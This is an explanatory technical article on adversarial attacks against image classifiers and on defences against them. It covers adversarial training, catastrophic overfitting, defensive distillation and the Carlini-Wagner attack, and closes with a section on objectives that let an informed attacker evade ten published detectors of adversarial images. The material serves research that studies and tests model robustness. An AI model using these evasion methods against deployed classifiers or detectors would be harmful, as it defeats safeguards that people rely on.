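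They tested the resulting networks with attacks transferred from networks not used in training, and reported the most damaging attack for each defence. The worst error rate for Inception ResNet v2 fell from 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 27.0% with the ensemble method, compared with 20.2% on unaltered images. For Inception v3 it fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The ensemble method also slightly raised the error rate on unaltered images and reduced resistance to white-box single-step attacks. With the largest set of source networks, the white-box single-step error rate for Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 43.3%.

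Ensemble adversarial training left white-box iterative attacks and the randomised single-step attack about as successful as before. It was therefore a defence against attacks transferred from other networks, and it relied on the network's owner keeping the weights secret.

A 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS tested defences against attacks from other teams. Tramèr and colleagues entered a network that came first of 70 submissions in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on an easy subset of ImageNet. They then published the network, and most of the leading teams built on it. The final winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. A version of Tramèr's network that randomly perturbed images first had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. Worst-case accuracy is more relevant than the average because a real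 attacker can choose the most effective attack.

### Single-step training returns

For the next few years, researchers who wanted white-box robustness mostly trained on multi-step examples, which takes several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that FGSM could do the job after all if each perturbation started from a random point. For each batch, their method does the following:

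1. Draw a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value and add it to the image.
2. Take a gradient-sign step of 1.25ε from there.
3. Clip the total perturbation to the budget.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

The method closely resembles training on R+FGSM, but it takes a much longer gradient step and can start from any random point within the budget, whereas R+FGSM starts from a random corner of a smaller box. Over ten training runs on MNIST, training on R+FGSM gave an average accuracy of 34.6% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With a uniform random start and a full step of ε, the average was 86.2% and the standard deviation was less than 1 point.

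On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Wong and colleagues reached 46.1% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, after 12 minutes of training on one graphics card. They said single-step training was as effective as multi-step training. That claim holds in comparison with the original multi-step work, which reported 45.8% but used a different network and a weaker test. When they applied the same modern speed-ups to multi-step training, it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, so single-step training was much faster but not quite as accurate under attack.

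The method was also fragile. With a zero start instead of a random one, or with a gradient step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. Wong and colleagues found that in such runs the network first became fairly robust, then lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), while its performance against FGSM improved. They called this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier failures of FGSM training. By monitoring accuracy under a short PGD attack and stopping training before the collapse, they could save a network with 38.9% accuracy.

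### What happens in the collapse

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples, since FGSM from a zero start changes each pixel value by exactly ε or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training on PGD examples with every pixel change pushed to exactly plus or minus ε. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

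They argued that the random start helps because it makes perturbations shorter. Clipping cuts off part of the step, and with Wong's settings the average L2 length is about the same as for plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start, both with early stopping. The shorter step is safer because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. This also means that the random start only postpones the problem. Without early stopping, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

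Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become highly non-linear around each image, much as Tramèr and colleagues had described.

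The collapse occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small, noisy changes. When the researchers set that filter to zero, gradient similarity recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at the two points differ. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, losing much of the speed advantage of a single step. The ImageNet results were less consistent with the pattern. At 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM training did not, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the experiment with other random seeds.

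More recent papers offer further explanations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. Here the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, and the effect resembles label leaking. These explanations may describe different aspects of the same event, and none has displaced the others.

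Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights of a network trained with plain FGSM, saving them every 25 batches. The collapse took only 75 batches. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the perturbations from the training attack and PGD had increasingly differed in direction. Measurements taken once per epoch would miss this divergence.

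Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The loss therefore did almost nothing to keep the optimiser away from the collapsed weights, or to move it off them once it was there. This means the network could drift into the degenerate minimum described in 2017 without being driven towards it.

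### Preventing it

*SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods on the same networks with the same settings. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard series of strong attacks. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

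| Training method | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 50.5% | 0.2 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 0.2 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 50.0% | 0.2 | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 0.6 | 5,612 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.5% | 25.3 | 2,943 s |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, removes label information during training, and ELLE encourages the loss to be locally linear. The best single-step methods came within half a point of multi-step training in well under half the time. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a faster remedy that adapts the norm used in the FGSM step. The basic version takes 1.02 times as long as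 plain FGSM training. A version with a noisy start and an extra consistency term reached 49.6% on the same benchmark.

These figures partly hide the collapses because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against a 10-step PGD attack on held-out images. A run that collapsed late is therefore scored at its earlier peak, which is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% here and zero in Wong's experiments. Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can also do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's robust accuracy was 14.4%, compared with 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for multi-step training.

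To counter the drift in the weights, Pan resets them to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. On CIFAR-10, the underlying training method collapsed in two of four runs without this safeguard and in none of the four runs with it, which averaged 50.5% robust accuracy. However, three of the four protected runs never triggered a reset, so the evidence that a reset can rescue a network comes mainly from one random seed. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. Resets also failed with plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

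Detecting a collapse requires a strong enough attack. In Pan's experiments, robust accuracy against a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86% while a 10-step attack was breaking the network. Even the 10-step attack did not always reveal a collapse. One collapsed network still scored well against it on held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set.

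## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against attacks like the ones it trains on. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, which uses no adversarial examples. It changes the labels a network learns from and aims to make the network's output less sensitive to small input changes in any direction. On MNIST it cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 95% to less than 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner built an attack that succeeded on every distilled network and image they tried.

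### Soft labels and temperature

Researchers had developed distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network labels the training images with its own probabilities, and the small network learns from these "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, which contains more information than the correct class alone.

Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. Both have a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit:

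pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defender does the following:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
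3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely. They also expected the high temperature to shrink the gradients that attackers use. The derivative of a probability with respect to a pixel value is

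∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) pᵢ Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded from this that, for fixed logits, a higher T always makes the network less sensitive, but this does not follow because the probabilities in the formula also depend on T. If two classes have logits 5 apart, raising T from 1 to 5 makes the derivative about six times larger. The logits also change during training. They assumed that the weights would preserve the lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, and said that this needed further formal analysis.

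### JSMA: an attack on a few pixels

The group tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which it had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). JSMA keeps the L0 norm small by making large changes to a few pixel values. It first computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel value. For each pair of pixel values it then adds up two quantities:

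- α, the rate at which the target class's output rises as both values increase
- β, the corresponding rate for all the other classes together

JSMA considers only pairs with a positive α and a negative β, and picks the pair with the largest −αβ. For example, it would pick a pair with α = 2 and β = −2, which scores 4, over a pair with α = 3 and β = −1, which scores 3. It then sets both input values in the chosen pair to a fixed high value, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

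Papernot and colleagues set the limit at 112 values, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image and 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to reach all nine wrong labels for each image. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
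| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Soft labels alone, at T = 1, gave almost no protection, so the effect came from raising the temperature.

Two further measurements seemed to confirm that the distilled networks were smoother. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and the average share of an MNIST image that JSMA had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack stopped at a limit of 14.3%, so the 14.08% average may mostly reflect that limit.

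### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published DeepFool in the same month as defensive distillation. It is an untargeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change. Suppose a classifier with two classes chooses its label by the sign of a function f(x). If f is linear, the shortest route to the boundary is

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. For f(x) = 2 and a gradient of length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away. A network is not linear, so after that step f might still be 0.3. If the gradient there has length 3, DeepFool takes another step of 0.1. It repeats this until it reaches the boundary and then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure of crossing it. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to every other class at each step and moves towards the nearest.

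Moosavi-Dezfooli's team compared DeepFool with L-BFGS and FGSM on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those of L-BFGS, and it ran at least 30 times faster. Each step is optimal only for a local linear approximation of the network, so DeepFool does not always find the closest adversarial example.

### Why the gradient disappeared

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner reported that L-BFGS, FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool all failed on distilled networks. They traced most of these failures to rounding.

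A network trained at T = 100 divides its logits by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times as large to reach confident probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100.

For example, with two classes, the gradient of either probability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the leading class.

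- With a logit gap of 5, the probabilities are 0.9933 and 0.0067, and p(1 − p) is about 0.0066. This is small but usable.
- With a logit gap of 500, the smaller probability is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, and p(1 − p) is zero.

At T = 100, a logit gap of 500 gives the same probabilities as a gap of 5 at T = 1. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary stays the same. The surface looks flat to the attacker only because the logits are so large. Increasing the gap by about 69 shrinks p(1 − p) by a factor of 10³⁰, so the tiny gradients that Papernot and colleagues measured did not require a smoother network.

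L-BFGS minimises −log p for the target class. In exact arithmetic the logarithm would cancel the exponential and leave a useful gradient, but this fails once p rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again when they divided the logits by T before the softmax or replaced the cross-entropy loss with a function of the logits.

The version of JSMA that Papernot's team had used on distilled networks took its derivatives from the probabilities, so it failed for the same reason. A version that uses the logits still has gradients, but it treats changes in every logit as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of a very unlikely class by 15, JSMA does not change the pixel, although the second increase has no effect on the label. Distillation magnifies all changes in the logits, including these irrelevant ones.

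FGSM still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This failure is weak evidence of robustness, because FGSM reached a randomly chosen label only 42% of the time on their undistilled MNIST network, even with a free choice of ε.

The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking, and that Papernot's group later extended the method to deal with numerical instabilities.

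### Building the Carlini-Wagner attack

The new attack searches for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen label t. Like L-BFGS, it adds a misclassification term to the size of the change:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c now multiplies the misclassification term, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label. Carlini and Wagner chose f so that it is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs t. Their preferred choice is the logit margin, the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit:

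f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the target is the second class. The margin is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. If the attack changes the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the margin becomes −0.3 and the classifier assigns the target label. The parameter κ sets how confident the wrong classification should be. With κ = 0, f stops at zero, and the optimiser then only shrinks the change to the image. With κ = 1, the optimiser keeps raising the target's logit relative to the others until it leads by 1.

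The margin is computed from the logits, before the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, the margin also grows 100-fold, and the attacker can compensate by dividing c by 100.

The next component keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective can leave a value stuck outside the range, where its gradient is zero. The attack avoids both problems with a new variable w for each pixel value:

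x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel value. For instance, w = −2, 0 and 2 give 0.018, 0.5 and 0.982. The optimiser can now move w freely, and the full objective is

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Carlini and Wagner solved the optimisation problem with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but needed more steps. The attack can also start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of ending in a poor local minimum.

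On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the smallest distance any c gave in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Finally, the attack rounds each pixel value to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. Rounding can undo the attack's small changes, a problem that earlier papers had mostly ignored. If rounding removes the wrong label, a search that adjusts one pixel value at a time restores it.

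### Seven ways to express misclassification

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases. For each case they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, which required up to 200,000 gradient computations.

With random targets and the tanh variable, four of the functions always succeeded: the logit margin, a smoothed version of it, cross-entropy, and another function based on the logarithm of the target's probability. The other three use probabilities without a logarithm. The margin between probabilities and its smoothed version each succeeded 44% of the time, and the shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 succeeded 55% of the time.

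Average distortion was 3.47 for the logit margin and 4.35 for cross-entropy. These values may be squared norms, since they are roughly the squares of the distances in the paper's other MNIST results. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven. Its success rates do not support that ranking, but cross-entropy did produce larger changes than the logit margin.

The choice of c explains this. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one of the probability-based losses, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and ½ at the adversarial example. A c large enough to get the optimiser moving is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary, where the size of the change barely affects the optimisation. The logit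 margin has a similar slope along the whole line, so a single c can work throughout.

### Attacks for the other norms

Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 norm directly, because the number of altered pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so the L0 version of the attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of f with respect to that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel contributed. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it, and runs the L2 attack on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the L0 attack returns its last successful result. JSMA instead starts with no altered pixels and adds more, and it cannot undo a bad early choice.

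The L-infinity norm is difficult to optimise for a different reason, which is that it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel value has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. The optimiser reduces the first while the second grows past it, and then the reverse happens. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers it by 10% and continues from the current solution. About 40 reductions bring τ down to 0.015.

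### The comparison with earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on undistilled networks with the same architecture as Papernot's. The table gives the average size of the successful changes for randomly chosen target labels. Success rates are 100% unless otherwise stated.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA, using logits | L0 | 56 | 58 |
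| JSMA, using probabilities | L0 | 45 | 110 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Iterative gradient sign (BIM) | L-infinity | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.26 (42% success) | 0.029 (51% success) |

DeepFool has no targeted version, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their L2 attack on the easiest of the nine targets for each image. On MNIST, the average distance was 1.36 for their attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.17 and 0.85. Choosing the easiest target gives their attack nine attempts per image, but the fivefold difference on CIFAR-10 is large.

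The advantage was greatest in L0 and L2. In L-infinity, BIM was nearly as good with much less computation, and it was slightly better for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. So the abstract's statement that the new attacks are "never worse" is not quite right.

On ImageNet the gap in targeted attacks was wider. FGSM reached a random target 2% of the time. BIM succeeded 99% of the time with an average L-infinity change of 0.01, and Carlini-Wagner always succeeded with an average change of 0.006, or about 1.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. JSMA could not run because it would have had to score about 7 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs of the image's 268,203 pixel values at every step. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner changed an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels.

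A weak attack can also give a wrong idea of what a network has learned. Papernot's group had used JSMA to alter an all-black image so that a network classified it as each digit in turn. People could recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, which might suggest that the network responds to a digit's shape. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with smaller changes, none of the digits was recognisable.

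The L2 and L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than BIM. The L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as an optimised JSMA. None of the attacks needed more than a few minutes per image, which is acceptable for testing a defence but far too slow for adversarial training.

### Distilled networks under the new attack

All three versions succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. These are the average sizes for random targets:

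| Norm | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%. The perturbations were still small, though, and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.023 is within the common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

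Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance to an adversarial example under the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so the higher temperature had disabled JSMA without moving the decision boundary further from the images.

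In a second test, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and gave them to a distilled one, without using the distilled network's gradients. To help the examples transfer, they used κ to make the wrong classification more confident. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to the distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40.

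Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it directly with a strong attack and show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network do not transfer to it. The transfer test works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

### Faster minimum-distance attacks

Carlini-Wagner is slow largely because it starts a new optimisation for each value of c. Later attacks control the size of the change more directly. *AEGIS* (2025), a paper on protecting the privacy of 3D facial avatars, explains that decoupled direction and norm (DDN), from 2019, takes only the direction of each step from the gradient and sets the size separately. The paper used DDN to estimate that a successful attack needed an average L2 norm of about 5.7, then tested other attacks at budgets of 6 and 12.

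The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, from 2021, works in the L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L-infinity norms. It limits the size of the change, tightening the limit when the image is adversarial and relaxing it when the image is not, so it approaches the decision boundary within a single run.

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat earlier ones, but each paper tests on different networks, with different settings and computing budgets. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps.

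They scored each attack against the smallest change that any attack had found for each image. Suppose these smallest changes measure 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three images, an average of 0.4. Another attack finds changes of 0.3 and 0.5 for the first two images and none up to 0.6 for the third, which counts as 0.6, so its average is 0.467. Its score is (0.6 − 0.467) / (0.6 − 0.4), or 67%. An attack that matched the best known result on every image would score 100%.

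DDN ranked first in L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and FMN was in the top five on both. The table gives the L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks for the best implementation of each attack.

| Network | DDN | FMN | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 67.2% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 85.2% | 60.3% | 58.0% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 98.0% | 93.9% | 95.2% | 27.1% |
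| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2% | 83.7% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial training with added data | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Carlini-Wagner did well on three of the networks even though Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search into 2,000 passes. Most implementations run 10,000 steps for each of several values of c. The benchmark therefore shows that DDN finds smaller changes within the same 2,000 passes, but it doesn't test whether Carlini-Wagner would catch up with its full number of steps. DeepFool failed almost completely on the network with obfuscated gradients, which is consistent with its design, since it uses the local gradient to estimate both the direction of the boundary and the distance to it.

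The choice of software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On the undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 96.0% of the time in one library and 65.3% in another. Some implementations computed separate gradients for the two logits whose difference defines the margin, which used up the allowed gradient computations faster.

Nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise make the step size independent of the gradient's length, and most reduce the step size as they run. Few use Adam or momentum. The logit margin has lasted better than the rest of the 2016 design. Most current attacks use the logit margin, cross-entropy, or a rescaled margin that also appears in AutoAttack.

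No single attack reached 100%, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for the best combinations. They started from seven minimum-distance attacks, including DDN and FMN but not Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. For each norm, a selection procedure repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the combined result most per pass. It chose FMN for L0, L1 and L-infinity. It never chose DDN for L2, where AttackBench had ranked it first. Both results can be right, because an attack can have the best average and still add little to a combination if others succeed on the same images with equally small changes.

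Scionis and colleagues built the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image at the standard L2 budgets, measured robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack. For one ImageNet network, it was 15.5% instead of 20.3%. Under the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

Scionis and colleagues also found that varying the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They warn that the results are not reliable for defences that obfuscate gradients or contain steps without gradients, because all the attacks in their pool follow the network's gradients.

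## Ten detectors of adversarial images, and the attacks that evaded them

By 2017 no published defence could make a network classify adversarial images correctly under a strong attack, and several groups had turned to detecting such images, which looked easier. A detector only has to recognise that someone has tampered with the image, and the system can then refuse to label it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and concluded that none withstood an attacker who knew how it worked.

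A detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary images it flags by mistake. Both rates matter because a detector that flags 80% of adversarial images is useful if it flags 1% of ordinary ones, but not if it flags 80% of those too.

### Four ways to spot an adversarial image

Three of the detectors used a second network or an extra class. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on ordinary images and adversarial versions of them. Its single output, Z_D, is positive when the network classifies an image as adversarial. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial images, and Metzen and colleagues attached a detection network to the classifier's inner layers.

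Another three detectors used principal component analysis (PCA), which expresses an image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial MNIST images contain far more of the last patterns than ordinary digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST. The last 74 of the 784 patterns lie mostly on the border, so they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, but a typical attack brightens those pixels slightly. The difference was specific to MNIST and disappeared on CIFAR-10. Of the other two PCA methods, one classified images from only their first few patterns, and the other applied PCA to the classifier's inner layers.

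Two detectors were statistical tests. Kernel density estimation compares an image's values in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the predicted label. It averages a similarity score that falls with distance, and flags the image if the average is too low. Maximum mean discrepancy tests whether a whole set of images comes from the same distribution as ordinary images.

The last two disturb the image or the network. One simply blurs the image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it. The other, by Feinman and colleagues, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. They left it on after training and ran each image through the network L times, which gives L lists of probabilities p₁ to p_L. The uncertainty is

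U(x) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖pₗ‖² − ‖(1/L) Σₗ pₗ‖²

If two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.50, and U is 0.32. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. The detector flags any image whose U exceeds a threshold τ, on the theory that an adversarial label is less stable than a correct one.

### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three attackers with different knowledge. The first is unaware of the detector and runs the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the classifier alone. The second has full knowledge of the classifier and detector, and can compute gradients through both. The third knows the detector's type and training method but not its parameters or exact training data, so it has to rely on adversarial images transferring from a substitute model.

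Several detectors failed even against the unaware attacker, who should have been easy to stop. Metzen's detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a false positive rate of 28%. The original paper on the detector that applied PCA to inner layers reported that it caught 80% of L-BFGS examples with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector's first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples on MNIST and flagged 37% of ordinary digits. The maximum mean discrepancy test found no significant difference between adversarial and ordinary images on CIFAR-10, even with a set of 10,000 images.

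### Adding the detector to the objective

For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with N + 1 classes, where Z is the classifier's list of N logits:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1 to N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

As long as the largest logit is positive, the extra class has the highest score exactly when Z_D is positive, which is when the detector flags the image. The attack then uses G in place of the logits:

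minimise ‖δ‖² + c max( maxᵢ≠ₜ G(x + δ)ᵢ − G(x + δ)ₜ, −κ )

Suppose the logits are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1 and the target is the second class, so the classifier already gives the wrong label. If Z_D is 0.2, the extra entry is (1 + 0.2) × 1.5 = 1.8, the margin is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the optimisation continues. If Z_D falls to −0.2, the extra entry is (1 − 0.2) × 1.5 = 1.2, the margin is −0.3, and the image is both misclassified as the target and undetected. The multiplication keeps the detector's entry on roughly the same scale as the logits, so a single c can work throughout, as it did in the original attack.

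Kernel density estimation has no logit, so here the attack gained a separate penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c [ ℓ(x + δ) + max( −log KDE(x + δ) − m, 0 ) ]

In this formula, ℓ is the usual logit margin, KDE is the density estimate and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty is zero once the image has a higher estimated density than half of the training images. The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, then altered it until the detector accepted it.

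Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector by replacing Z_D with U(x) − τ, but it still caught 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty depends on probabilities instead of logits, so no value of c worked well. They then removed U from the objective. They drew several fixed versions of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and minimised the sum of the logit margins over all of them. If every version gives an image the target label, a new random version probably will too, and the image's uncertainty is then low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

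The table lists the results by detector. Distances are average L2 norms for targeted attacks, first without the detector and then with it. A dash means Carlini and Wagner gave no figure.

| Detector | Against the unaware attacker | Distance for the informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network | Caught 98% on MNIST | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.31 |
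| Network on inner layers | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives, on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | — |
| First components only | — | Below that of an undefended convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | Failed on both | — |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Failed on both | — |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
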